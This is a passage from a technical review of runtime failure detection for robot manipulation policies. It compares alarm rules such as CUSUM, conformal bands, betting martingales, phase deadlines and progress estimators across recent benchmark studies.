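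The policy matters about as much. *SAFE* tested STAC with ten samples per step on two VLAs performing the ten long LIBERO tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, a failed run scored higher than a successful one 85% of the time for π0-FAST but only 48% of the time for π0, slightly worse than guessing. Even the number of actions a policy executes before re-planning has a large effect. On PushT, STAC caught 95% of failures when the policy executed eight actions per chunk and 61% when it executed two. Agia and colleagues suggest that the scene changes little during two actions, so successive plans look alike even in failing runs.

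Averaging over different kinds of failure adds to the difficulty. Suppose that 80% of the failures in a benchmark are slow. A rule that detects 90% of slow failures and 20% of sudden ones detects 76% overall. A rule that detects 60% of slow failures and 90% of sudden ones detects 66% overall. The first rule looks better, although it misses most of the sudden failures, such as drops and collisions.

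A proper test of the rule of thumb would apply a latest-score threshold, a window and a CUSUM to the same scores, tune each to the same false-alarm rate over whole runs, and report sudden and slow failures separately. None of the experiments above did this. Their running sums also lack CUSUM's slack and reset, so the late alarms from those sums are not evidence against the accumulated rule the theory recommends.

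### Results for particular kinds of failure

A few experiments distinguish between kinds of failure, but they compare scores, not alarm rules. *VLA-FAIL* combines a score for unusual internal features with one for disagreement between successive action chunks. The feature score tended to catch more failures on tasks where the policy retried an action endlessly or fell back on default motions that did not suit the situation. Over all tasks, the disagreement score was more accurate and the feature score gave earlier alarms, but only the combination was reliable from task to task.

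The disagreement score is weak on loops, plausibly because a policy that keeps retrying the same grasp may also keep predicting the same plan, so its successive chunks agree. *FailureSpot* found three recurring types of failure in VLAs, and in one of them successive chunks remained very similar although the task kept failing. *FailureSpot* therefore uses the size of the robot's actions as well as their consistency. It also found that different policies tend to fail in different ways, so a score that works well for one may miss the usual failures of another.

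*Progress Probes P²* (2026) comes closest to testing a trend-based monitor on both kinds of failure. The monitor estimates how far a task has progressed and raises an alarm when the estimate falls too far behind the normal course. In the paper's real-robot examples, the estimate crossed the threshold close to the start of the failure and stayed within the normal range in successful runs. The monitor did worse on a task with coffee beans, where failures could happen by chance even when the policy's actions resembled those in its training data. That fits the idea that measures of progress are better suited to slow failures. However, the coffee bean failures also affected only a small part of the image, so a closer camera might have helped as much as a different alarm rule.

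## How is a running sum kept from raising the alarm merely because a run is long?

A successful run stops when the task is done, while most failed runs continue to the time limit. So if every score is positive, the running sum ends higher in failed runs, even if no single score is unusual. Römer and colleagues blamed this effect for the late alarms that running sums raised in their tests.

### A sum that works as a timer

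Suppose a broken monitor outputs a score of 1 at every re-planning step, whatever the robot does, so its running sum equals the number of steps. The time limit is 52 steps, and the longest of 19 successful calibration runs lasted 39. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 calibration runs and a false-alarm target of 5%. With those numbers, conformal calibration sets the threshold at the highest calibration total, which here is 39. Every run still going at step 40 then sets off the alarm, 12 steps before the limit.

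This monitor does no better than a timer set to 40 steps, which needs no cameras or neural network. Both catch every failure that runs to the limit, and both meet the false-alarm bound, because a new successful run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of outlasting all 19 calibration runs.

Real benchmarks come close to this example. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT 500 times on a LIBERO suite. Successful runs took a median of 13 re-planning steps and failed runs took 28, and the number of steps alone separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers also tested four scores that measure disagreement between predicted actions. The table shows how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%.

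| Source of the disagreement | Whole run | First five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the instruction | 84% | 48% |
| Altering the camera image | 96% | 44% |
| Adding noise to the internal features | 100% | 54% |
| Comparing successive action chunks | 100% | 63% |

Only 14 of the 500 runs failed, so the figures for the first five steps are imprecise, and none differs clearly from 50%. The scores were peaks of a windowed average, not running sums, but longer runs inflate peaks too, because each extra step is another chance to reach a new high.

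The usual remedy in evaluations is to cut every run to the length of the shortest success before comparing scores, as *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, elapsed time alone flagged every failure on one LIBERO suite, with false alarms in 10% of successful runs. After the cut, it did no better than guessing. The stall monitor of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ranked a failed run above a successful one 98% of the time without a similar control, and 64% of the time with it.

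Cutting the runs short also discards the late evidence needed to detect slow failures. Li and colleagues therefore used a method from survival analysis that compares only the runs still going at a given step. They applied it to a harder version of the suite with an extra mug on the table, where 51 of 500 runs failed. In the first seven steps, only the disagreement from rewording the instruction did better than guessing, at 60 to 62%. By about step 12, the feature-noise and successive-chunk scores had overtaken it and reached 70 to 79%. The successes still running by then are mostly slow ones, so the late figures measure how well a score separates failures from slow successes.

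### When a timer is good enough

An alarm based on run length can still be useful. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a rule that stopped every run at step 168 of 220. Compared with never stopping, the rule added 0.004 resets per completed task, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Their stall monitor added 0.084.

Under the assumed costs, the timer breaks even only if it interrupts fewer than about one in 150 successful runs.

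A timer is therefore a good way to detect stalls and loops in tasks whose duration varies little and where waiting does no damage. It is also a minimum standard for learned monitors, which should raise the alarm earlier or catch more failures than a timer with the same false-alarm rate.

### A threshold that rises with the sum

One way to correct for length is to let the threshold vary during the run. *SAFE*, Xu and colleagues and *Foresight* (2026) all use such a threshold, called a conformal band. A typical construction has four steps:

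1. Line up a set of successful runs by step number, and compute the average score mₜ and the spread φₜ at each step t.
2. For each of M other successful runs, find the largest value of (zₜ − mₜ)/φₜ, where zₜ is the run's score at step t.
3. Use the conformal formula for a constant threshold to pick one of these M values, and call it q.
4. Raise the alarm when zₜ exceeds mₜ + qφₜ.

Each run in the second set contributes a single number, so the false-alarm bound applies to whole runs. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) also removes the most extreme runs from the first set before computing the spread, so that a few outliers do not widen the band.

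If z is a running sum, the band rises with it, and a total of 30 at step 30 counts as normal. This works while enough successful runs are still going. In the example with the broken monitor, no successful run provides data after step 39. A common way to fill the gap is to repeat each run's final value up to the time limit.

That makes the alarm act as a timer again. Suppose successful runs last 30 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and q is 2.25. After step 39, the band stays at 30 + 2.25 × 4 = 39, while the total keeps rising and exceeds it at step 40.

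If z is the latest score instead, the repeated values make the late threshold depend on how successful runs end, though they do not create a timer. If scores are low once the object is in place, the threshold will be low too, and a slow run that is going well could set off a false alarm. If scores peak as the gripper lets go, the threshold may be too high to catch a stall.

*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, a July 2026 study by Ziyang Rao and colleagues, measured how often failed runs outlast the successful runs used for calibration. With the policy π0.5 on LIBERO, successful runs lasted 15.5 steps on average, and failed runs lasted 28, 30 or 52 depending on the suite. The longest of 50 calibration successes typically lasted 38 or 39 steps. Of the failed runs, 53% lasted longer, and 16% of all re-planning steps in failed runs fell where the band had no real data. Across eight combinations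 of policy and benchmark, between 26% and 55% of failed runs outlasted the longest calibration success.

Rao and colleagues argue that the conditions for conformal calibration no longer hold in this region, because the band compares a live score with frozen ones. The false-alarm bound still holds, since it concerns only successful runs, and a new successful run has at most a 1 in 51 chance of outlasting all 50 calibration runs. But detection becomes less reliable, because a late alarm, or the lack of one, is weak evidence of how the robot is doing.

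Yang and colleagues avoid repeated values by stretching or shrinking every successful run to the same length. This fills the whole band with real scores, but the part of the band that applies at a given step depends on the run's final length, which is unknown while the run is under way. If the monitor measures progress against a limit of 52 steps, step 26 counts as halfway, although many successful runs have finished by then.

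### One CUSUM peak per run

Rao and colleagues replace the band with a CUSUM and a constant threshold. Their score works for flow-matching policies, which turn random numbers into an action chunk through a series of small changes, ten for π0.5. For each change, the network outputs a velocity, which gives its direction and size. If only one chunk makes sense, every velocity points straight at it, and the path from noise to action is a straight line at constant speed. If several chunks are plausible or the scene is unfamiliar, the target shifts along the way and the path bends. The score, denoising acceleration, measures the bending over p changes as

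p × (|v₁ − v₀| + … + |vₚ₋₁ − vₚ₋₂|) / (|v₀| + … + |vₚ₋₁|),

where v₀ to vₚ₋₁ are the velocities. A straight path at constant speed scores 0. A path with four velocities of equal size and one right-angled turn scores √2, or about 1.41.

The policy computes these velocities anyway, so the score requires almost no extra computation. It serves as a substitute for drawing many chunks and measuring their spread. Across twelve combinations of policy and benchmark, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. For failure detection, Rao and colleagues leave out the end of the path, where numerical errors are largest.

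They then pass the score to a CUSUM. The normal level μ is the average score in 50 successful runs, and the slack is a quarter of the standard deviation. They record the CUSUM's highest value in each of the 50 runs. For a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest of these peaks. Runs of different lengths need no alignment or padding, because each contributes only its peak.

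With the broken monitor, μ is 1, so each new score adds nothing and the CUSUM stays at zero for all 52 steps. When scores are noisy, a longer run still gives the CUSUM more chances to raise an alarm. If noise alone causes an alarm in 10% of runs that last 15.5 steps, and the risk per step is constant, it causes one in about 30% of runs that last 52 steps. A score with no information about failure could therefore appear to detect about 30% of failures in the longer runs.

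The conformal proof also requires μ and the slack to come from different runs than the threshold, but Rao and colleagues use the same 50 runs for all three. The effect seems small, since the median false-alarm rate in their tests was 9.7%.

### What the CUSUM caught and missed

Rao and colleagues tested nine scores with four policies on LIBERO and on 18 single-skill RoboCasa tasks, all in simulation. They used the same CUSUM and calibration method for every score and repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the results for denoising acceleration. The lead is the median number of action chunks between the alarm and the end of the run.

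| Policy | LIBERO: failures caught | LIBERO: lead | RoboCasa: failures caught | RoboCasa: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85% | 19 | 49% | 21 |
| SmolVLA | 87% | 18 | 77% | 34 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 53% | 18 | 55% | 26 |
| VLA-JEPA | 82% | 28 | 40% | 23 |

The average detection rate was 0.66. *SAFE*'s score did slightly better at 0.68, but it needs failed runs for training, and its results varied more between repetitions. STAC, which draws 32 chunks per step, reached 0.60. A simpler score, which measures how straight the path is, reached 0.65. The two path-based scores raised their alarms a median of 17 to 34 chunks before the timeout.

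The study did not test a timer, but its figures allow a rough comparison. With π0.5 on LIBERO, a timer set to the length of the longest successful calibration run would have caught the 53% of failed runs that lasted longer, about 13 chunks before the limit. The CUSUM caught 85%, with a median lead of 19 chunks. The comparison favours the CUSUM somewhat, because the timer would give false alarms in only about 2% of successful runs. Even so, many of the failed runs that the CUSUM caught were too short for the timer to catch.

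The experiment used the same CUSUM for every score, so it compared the scores without testing the CUSUM against other alarm rules. The argument for using a CUSUM instead of a band is therefore based on the missing late data.

In one failed run, the robot grasped a pitcher and made steady progress until about the 21st chunk, when the pitcher slipped from the gripper. The score rose sharply, and the CUSUM crossed its threshold several chunks later. A threshold on the latest score might have reacted at once, but it might also have reacted to brief spikes like those in a successful run that Rao and colleagues show for comparison. The CUSUM stayed low throughout that run. It responds later because it ignores such spikes. An immediate alarm would not have prevented the slip, because the pitcher had already left the gripper when the score rose.

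Most of the missed failures were of two kinds. In some, the policy was confidently wrong, as when it turned on the wrong stove burner. It had settled on a single plan, so the path from noise to action was nearly straight, and no alarm rule could have recovered the missing signal. In others, the task required precise movements, such as pressing a small microwave button or placing a lid on a blender, and the errors that caused failure barely changed the score.

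Many false alarms occurred when the robot paused to find an object or needed several attempts to grasp one, but then finished the task. Rao and colleagues attribute these to the benchmark, which records only the final outcome, and argue that the score had detected real trouble. They are still false alarms for an operator who stops the robot at each alarm, because the robot would have recovered by itself.

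### Betting on the scores step by step

Conformal methods can also update the evidence at every step, with a guarantee that holds for runs of any length. The monitor first ranks the latest score among all n scores so far, which gives a conformal p-value:

pₙ = (number of higher scores + λ × number of equal scores) / n.

A random number λ between 0 and 1 breaks ties, and the latest score counts as tied with itself. So if the twentieth score is the highest yet, p is λ/20, which is below 0.05. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that if the scores are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

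The monitor then places imaginary bets that low p-values will be more common than they would be if the p-values were evenly spread. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a payoff, such as 1/(2√p), that averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread. In that case the bets are fair, which makes the wealth a martingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.1, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 10. P-values of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09 raise the wealth to 2.5, then 6.25, then 10.4, so the alarm sounds at the third step.

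A long run does not by itself raise the wealth. With the broken monitor, all scores are equal, the p-values are random, and the wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per step. To counter this shrinkage, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas restart the bets at every possible change time and give each starting time a weight. The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm if the weights add up to at most 1, and instead guarantees a minimum average time to a false alarm if every weight is 1.

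Robot scores are not exchangeable, because their normal level changes during a task and each score depends on earlier ones. Suppose a healthy robot moves through free air for ten steps and then grasps for five, and every grasping score is higher than all ten earlier scores. Those five steps typically multiply the wealth by about 21, so if the bets restart when the grasp begins, the wealth would pass 10 although nothing is wrong.

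Comparing each score with the same phase of earlier successful runs would remove that problem but not the dependence between steps. In an extreme case, the lighting gives a healthy run the same rank at every step. If that rank gives p = 0.1, each step multiplies the wealth by 1.58, and the alarm sounds at the sixth step. About 23% of healthy runs would set off the alarm within 50 steps in this case, when at most 10% should.

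Betting can still work when scores depend on one another, as long as the payoff averages at most 1 given everything that has happened so far in the run. Designing such a payoff requires knowing how healthy scores depend on earlier ones. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) takes this approach and limits false alarms for every process that fits a given model. Such a model would be hard to obtain for a learned policy in a kitchen.

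A more promising use is to bet on whole runs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends conformal martingales for checking whether a detector's operating conditions still match those of its calibration. An engineer could feed such a martingale the CUSUM peak of each successful run. Growing wealth would be a sign that the kitchen, the camera or the policy had changed and that the threshold needed recalibrating.

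### What each calibration guarantees

The table compares the false-alarm guarantees of the methods.

| Calibration | Guarantee | Runs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| One peak per run, from single scores, a running sum or a CUSUM | A new run has at most a probability α of any false alarm | Successful runs that resemble the calibration runs |
| Band based on each run's largest deviation | The same | The same, but late alarms may rest on repeated values |
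| Separate percentile at each step | A limit on false alarms at that step, not over the run | Successful runs still going at that step |
| Betting within a run | At most a probability α of ever raising a false alarm | Runs whose healthy scores are equally likely in any order |
| Threshold adjusted after every success | A long-run false-alarm rate close to α | The whole series of successful runs, even if conditions change |

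*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that correlated data and changing conditions may undermine its conformal guarantee on real robots. Only changes between runs threaten the guarantee, because the method uses one peak value per run.

Li and colleagues measured two such changes. They set a threshold that 10% of re-planning steps should exceed. When they applied it to a different LIBERO suite, 39% of steps exceeded it. Within a single suite, the share was 16% in ordinary runs but 33% when the robot re-planned more often at high scores. The extra re-planning had changed which situations the monitor scored, so calibration runs should include any response the robot makes to the score.

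The last row of the table describes the method in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, which works with scores between 0 and 1. After each successful run, the threshold rises by 0.045 if there was a false alarm and falls by 0.005 if there was none. The two adjustments balance when one successful run in ten has a false alarm. After N successful runs, the overall false-alarm rate is within 21/N of 10%, a margin of about two percentage points when N is 1,000. This bound holds even if the scores are dependent or the conditions change.

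The bound applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all successful runs, so the rate can be much higher for a while. In simulation it was 8 to 9% overall but 19 to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The method also requires knowing how each run would have ended. If every alarm stops the robot, no one learns which alarms were false, so an operator would have to let some runs continue after an alarm.

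## How can a monitor tell a stall or a loop from slow but sound work?

Calibration can stop a monitor from treating a long run as a failed one, but it cannot add evidence that the score lacks. Many scores measure how sure the policy is of its next motion, and a stuck policy can be very sure. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that misses the handle of a microwave. The camera images show the miss, but the policy makes the pulling motion anyway and ends up moving back and forth in front of the closed door. Memory can prevent loops, but it can also prolong them. This policy bases each prediction on its own earlier images and actions, so the failed attempt keeps influencing what it does next.

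Scores based on surprise can be lower during a stall than during normal work. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested chains of three kitchen skills, where a later skill often stalled because an earlier one had left the scene in an unfamiliar state. They measured surprise as the difference between each camera image and a network's prediction of it. When the arm stands still, the next image is almost identical to the last and easy to predict, so the score did worse than guessing at picking out stalls.

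According to *D-World* (2026), a policy's stated confidence that its next action chunk will succeed does not distinguish between the causes of slow progress, and its expectations also fail when confidence is high. A robot may correctly expect another small camera movement to go as planned even though the movement brings the task no closer to completion, so a monitor needs some measure of progress to detect slow failures.

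### Deadlines for each phase

The simplest method is to divide a task into phases, such as reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. Engineers record when each successful run enters each phase, then set a deadline by which most of those runs had entered it. Suppose the deadline for grasping is 9 seconds, because 90% of successful runs have grasped the object by then, and a timer for the whole run would sound at 20 seconds. If an arm hovers over the object without grasping it, the phase deadline triggers an alarm 11 seconds before the timer would.

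This method needs successful runs with labelled phases and a way to recognise the current phase. It also can't flag a problem until the deadline passes, however early the trouble began. A 90% deadline flags a tenth of successful runs at each phase, so over four phases it would flag 34% of them at least once if the delays were independent. Calibrating on each successful run's largest overrun avoids this accumulation.

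If the clock starts with the run, one harmless delay can make every later phase late. If it restarts at each phase, many small delays can go unnoticed.

### Sparse internal features

A November 2026 study, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, uses phase deadlines only to label its training data. Its monitor, MIND, then has to recognise trouble without being told how much time has passed. It works in four steps:

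1. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained on the policy's internal numbers, rewrites them as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. MIND uses the features that reliably match a concept, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper about to close".
2. For each of these features, MIND records whether it is active now, the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active, and how often it switched on or off in the last 16.
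3. A simple statistical model combines these numbers into a failure score. Its healthy examples are frames from successful runs, and its failing examples are frames after the start of a failure.
4. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. The threshold allows false alarms in 5% of the successful training runs.

A failure starts at the last drop or at the deadline for a phase the run never reached, whichever came first. The deadline is the time by which 90% of successful runs had reached that phase. Training leaves out the frames of a failed run from before the failure starts, because the robot may still have been doing well.

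The running means help separate a delayed grasp from one that never happens. When a slow arm grasps the bowl, the "bowl grasped" feature turns on and its averages start to rise. If the grasp fails, the averages stay at zero, while the feature for moving down may flicker as the arm hovers. At 20 frames per second, the three windows cover 0.2, 0.8 and 3.2 seconds. Waiting for three high frames adds only 0.1 seconds and prevents a single noisy frame from causing an alarm.

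In simulation, removing MIND's memory (its running means and switching rates) lowered the chance that a failed run scored higher than a successful one from 89% to 81% on one LIBERO suite and from 92% to 79% on another. MIND also raised alarms sooner than a timer that went off when a run had lasted longer than 95% of successful runs. Depending on the policy and suite, MIND's median alarm came 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, compared with 49 to 158 for the timer.

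The evidence from a real robot is much weaker. An arm running π0.5 had to place a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. It failed 11 of 19 attempts, always while placing the lid. MIND caught 8 of the 11 failures and gave one false alarm in the 8 successes. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. That is long enough for the 1.05-second automatic stop in the earlier example, but not for a human takeover.

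With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval is 39% to 94% for the detection rate and 0.3% to 53% for the false-alarm rate. These results come from the best of several versions the researchers had specified in advance. The standard version ranked a failed run above a successful one 70% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing.

Operators stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so the recordings contained little failing behaviour to learn from. In a second task, stacking cups, the best version caught all six failures at the second cup but none of the four at the first. Those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

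### Estimated progress and its slope

A network can also estimate progress directly. Wagh and colleagues trained one to estimate from a single image how much of the current skill was complete, from 0 to 1. The training target was the share of a successful run that had elapsed. Because the network receives only one image, it cannot base its estimate on elapsed time. Training also lowered its estimates for images from the ends of failed attempts.

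The alarm goes off when the slope of this estimate over eight samples stays too flat for three samples in a row. The level alone would mislead, because it is low at the start of every skill and can be high when the robot gets stuck, as in one run where the arm stalled at an estimated 0.70. With a sample every 0.15 seconds, the rule needs about 1.4 seconds of images. In simulation, it caught 95% of stalls with a 7% false-alarm rate. Wagh and colleagues chose the threshold for this test using recorded runs.

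The method did much worse on a real robot, where the alarm sounded if estimated progress had not reached 0.45 by a deadline midway through the skill. Over 45 trials, this rule caught 50% of failures and had a 26% false-alarm rate, and the underlying score was not clearly better than guessing. The monitor used only a camera outside the robot, which often could not show that a grasp had failed, since an arm can make a convincing placing motion with an empty gripper. Because both the alarm rule and the setting changed, the drop in performance cannot be attributed to the camera alone.

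A fixed limit on the slope has another weakness, because careful insertion is naturally slower than moving through free air. *Reflex* (2026) instead compares the robot's recent behaviour with successful runs of the same task. It estimates the current phase from up to five successful runs and finds the most similar window in every successful run. Slow movement can then count as normal in a delicate phase. The window covers about 5% of a typical run, or 2 seconds of a 40-second task. The method needs no limit on how far the arm must move, but it needs recorded successes for each task.

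### Repeated states and motions

A slope test can miss a loop because part of each cycle looks like progress. Searching for repetition is more direct. *Probing an Embodied LLM* defines a loop as a sequence of at least three actions that occurs at least twice in the same run. A sequence of three different actions therefore needs at least six actions to qualify.

That definition suits a robot that chooses from a short list of actions. Continuous motions never repeat exactly, so a monitor needs a tolerance. For example, it might count a grasp as a repeat if the gripper closes within 5 millimetres of its last attempt. A tight tolerance misses loops with small variations, but a loose one flags useful repetition, such as the similar movements involved in stirring, wiping or packing several items. Checking whether the scene has changed helps with packing, because each successful cycle leaves one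 fewer item on the table. It helps less with stirring, where the visible change may be slight.

Li, Chen and colleagues avoid comparing motions. A separate model compares the images before and after each action chunk and estimates the change in progress, p, between −1 and 1. Their system adds these changes to a total P, which starts at 0:

- if p is positive or zero, P rises by (1 − P)p;
- if p is negative, P falls by P|p|.

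The system classifies the robot as stuck when two chunks in a row have a p of at most 0.03, or when three chunks have passed since P last rose more than 0.03 above its previous peak.

Suppose P is 0.50 and p then alternates between 0.10 and −0.10. P moves to 0.55, 0.495, 0.546 and 0.491. Poor chunks never occur twice in a row, so the first count misses the loop. The last three values are all below the peak of 0.55, so the second count catches it. If the arm and gripper are both moving substantially, the system postpones any intervention, because a grasp may be under way. The main weakness is that every decision depends on the progress model, which may not register small but necessary movements.

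### Questions about recent images

A general-purpose vision-language model can serve as a monitor without training on failures, but it needs context. Sentinel's video monitor receives the elapsed time and the time limit because, as Agia explains, a slow robot's partial progress can be hard to tell from failure.

*FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also gives the model images from the start of the current skill. About once a second, the model compares them with current images and a summary of changes in position and contact, then outputs "in progress", "success" or "failure". The starting images let it assess total progress instead of the tiny change since the last check.

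In 100 simulated trials with a humanoid robot under human control, the model caught 48 of 50 failures and accepted 46 of 50 successes. Both missed failures were grasps that the model still labelled "in progress" after the attempt had ended. The trials included drops, collisions and misplaced objects, but no long stalls or loops, so they provide little evidence about the hardest cases.

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of progress. Its model divides a task into stages and phases, each with a target. The robot earns credit when its hand gets at least 2 centimetres closer to the target than it has been before, or when the model confirms that the phase is complete. An arm that circles its target therefore stops earning credit after its closest approach. Continuing to hold an object does not count as progress towards placing it.

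The model can still misjudge the scene. In one run, it sent the policy an instruction to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. Of 48 simulated runs that failed both with and without the model's help, 35 triggered a stall alert, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody had labelled the actual stalls.

Large models are also slow. Waiting for answers took up 87% of the running time in the tests by Shen and colleagues. In *VLCP* (2026), where a model checks the robot every 50 steps and can rewrite its control program, the median wait was 18.8 seconds. More frequent checks would catch a missed grasp sooner but add more waiting.

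A smaller, specialised model can be much faster. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained one that uses eight recent sets of images to estimate the current phase, the probability of failure and the probability that the task is complete. The model takes 180 to 200 milliseconds to do this. They connected it to a system that starts a prepared recovery routine when it reports a failure.

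| Result | Packing reels (real robot) | Sorting tools (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures during the trials | 18 | 12 |
| Failures detected | 15 | 11 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 | 11 |
| False recovery triggers | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 35 | 39 |

These are the strongest real-robot results among the progress monitors described here, but they cover only one real task. At least 22 of the real trials contained no failure. Even with no false triggers in 22 trials, the true false-trigger rate could be as high as 13% at 95% confidence. The results also combine all kinds of failure and omit detection delays, so they do not measure how well the monitor separates stalls from slow work.

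Ajith and colleagues found that phases were easier to learn than failures. With 52 labelled runs, the monitor identified the phase correctly 93% of the time, but its average precision for failures was only 46%. Average precision measures how well the monitor ranks failing moments above healthy ones. With 100 labelled runs, average precision rose to 72%. Phase estimates can also flicker, which could restart a phase clock by mistake. In a comparison model, training that supervised every moment and penalised inconsistent predictions cut false phase changes from 15% to 5%.

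### How long to wait

Suppose a robot's gripper closes on nothing at the first attempt in two runs. In one run, the policy moves the gripper a centimetre and succeeds on the second attempt. In the other, it repeats the same motion and misses five times in a row. The two runs may look identical after the first miss, so an alarm at that point would interrupt both.

The next table assumes that 80% of runs with a first miss are sound, with a 60% chance of success on each retry. The other 20% are stuck and never succeed.

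| Misses before the alarm | Sound runs interrupted | Delay after the first miss | Chance that the robot is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 s | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 4 s | 38% |
| 3 | 16% | 8 s | 61% |
| 4 | 6% | 12 s | 80% |
| 5 | 3% | 16 s | 91% |

Each extra attempt the monitor waits for adds four seconds of delay but removes fewer false alarms than the one before. Checking whether the robot repeats the same attempt gives a better trade-off between delay and false alarms. Suppose a stuck robot always repeats its previous attempt, while a sound robot repeats it and misses in 10% of retries. An alarm at the first repeated miss would then have a delay of four seconds and interrupt 14% of sound runs. An alarm that counts misses of any kind would need eight seconds to reach a similar false-alarm rate.

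A simpler option is a fixed limit on retries. In *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* (2026), the robot tries again after an empty grasp until it reaches the limit, then asks the user what to do. This prevents endless loops, but a corrected attempt counts toward the limit the same as an identical one.

Engineers can base the limit on pauses on successful runs. Shen and colleagues run a policy alone 15 times on each of 65 simple tasks and find the longest period without measured progress in each successful run. They set the limit for a skill at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of these periods. If the 95th percentile is 4 seconds, the limit is 6 seconds.

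With at most 15 successes per skill, that percentile is close to the longest pause observed, so it is sensitive to one unusual run. The calculation also measures progress from the arm's motion, whereas the live monitor uses the target and the phase, so a pause that is normal by one measure may not be normal by the other.

For their main policy, Shen and colleagues set the limit to 6 seconds by hand. But the model normally checks only every 8 seconds, and progress early in an interval counts for the whole interval. So a stall can last roughly 8 to 16 seconds, plus the time the model takes to answer, before the alert.

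Waiting much longer may help little. In *CoachSI* (2026), 97% of attempts to continue from a stalled state with the original instruction made no further progress within 320 steps (16 seconds at 20 steps per second). These robots had already stalled, so the figure does not show how many shorter pauses would have ended on their own. Some do, since Rao and colleagues found temporary stalls, which they counted as false alarms.

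Considering corrections too often can also lower the success rate. When Li, Chen and colleagues removed the progress test and let their system consider a correction at every chunk, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 91.0%, slightly below the 91.5% of the policy alone.

How long a monitor should wait also depends on what the robot is touching. An arm that has stalled in free air can usually stay there for 8 seconds without doing harm. In the earlier example of an arm closing a drawer on a rigid obstacle, the force would rise by another 40 newtons in that time.

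## How can a sudden failure be caught in time?

When a cup starts to slip, there is no time to count missed attempts. There may not even be time for the monitor to compute its next score, because most monitors do so only when the policy predicts a new action chunk. Engineers can check the robot more often, so that the alarm comes sooner after the first contact or slip, or they can look for signs that appear before the contact or slip happens.

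### The wait inside a chunk

Suppose a chunk lasts half a second. If trouble begins just after the policy has taken in an image, no score can reflect it for half a second, and an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 cm in that time. Computing the score then takes another 0.05 seconds, and braking takes 0.4 seconds. Changing the alarm rule does not shorten the delay before a score is available, because every rule uses the same score.

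Let d be the time in seconds from the first detectable sign to the harm. If the sign appears at a random moment during the chunk, the chance of stopping the arm in time is

(d − 0.45) / 0.5

for d between 0.45 and 0.95. With 0.7 seconds between sign and harm, the arm stops in time in half of all cases. With less than 0.45 seconds, it never does.

A monitor that scores every camera image does much better. At 20 images per second, the wait is at most 0.05 seconds. If computing a score takes 0.01 seconds, the arm can always stop when d is at least 0.46. Braking then takes up most of the response time, so faster scoring would help little.

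Frequent scores also shorten the wait for more evidence. A rule that needs three high scores in a row takes 1 to 1.5 seconds with one score per chunk, but only 0.1 to 0.15 seconds with one per image. Three scores from successive images are weaker evidence than three scores half a second apart, because the images are so alike, but they still filter out a single bad image. The advice to use only the latest score for sudden failures therefore matters most when scores are infrequent.

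### Monitors that interrupt a chunk

The cameras keep recording while the arm executes a chunk, although the policy ignores the images. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, use these images to decide when to abandon a chunk. Their method has four steps:

1. A small network predicts how the policy's visual features should change over the next few motions, given the current features and the motion under way. It learns this from human demonstrations.
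2. The monitor compares the predicted change with the actual one. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when the two changes point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.
3. The threshold is the median of the recent scores plus a multiple of their median distance from it. The alarm sounds when the score stays above the threshold for a set number of steps, so a single spike has no effect.
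4. The robot discards the rest of the chunk and the policy predicts a new one. A correction steers this prediction towards motions that should undo the deviation.

The moving threshold suits sudden deviations but can miss gradual ones. Once the scores have risen steadily across the whole recent window, the newest score is less than two median distances above the median, however steep the rise. The alarm therefore does not go off if the multiplier is 2 or more.

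Pan and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks, using 5,000 runs per row of this table.

| Method | Success rate | Policy predictions per run | Computing time per motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 motions per chunk | 65.4% | 5.7 | 8.1 ms |
| 30 motions per chunk | 69.4% | 9.4 | 10.0 ms |
| 50 motions per chunk, with the monitor | 73.1% | 6.9 | 10.0 ms |

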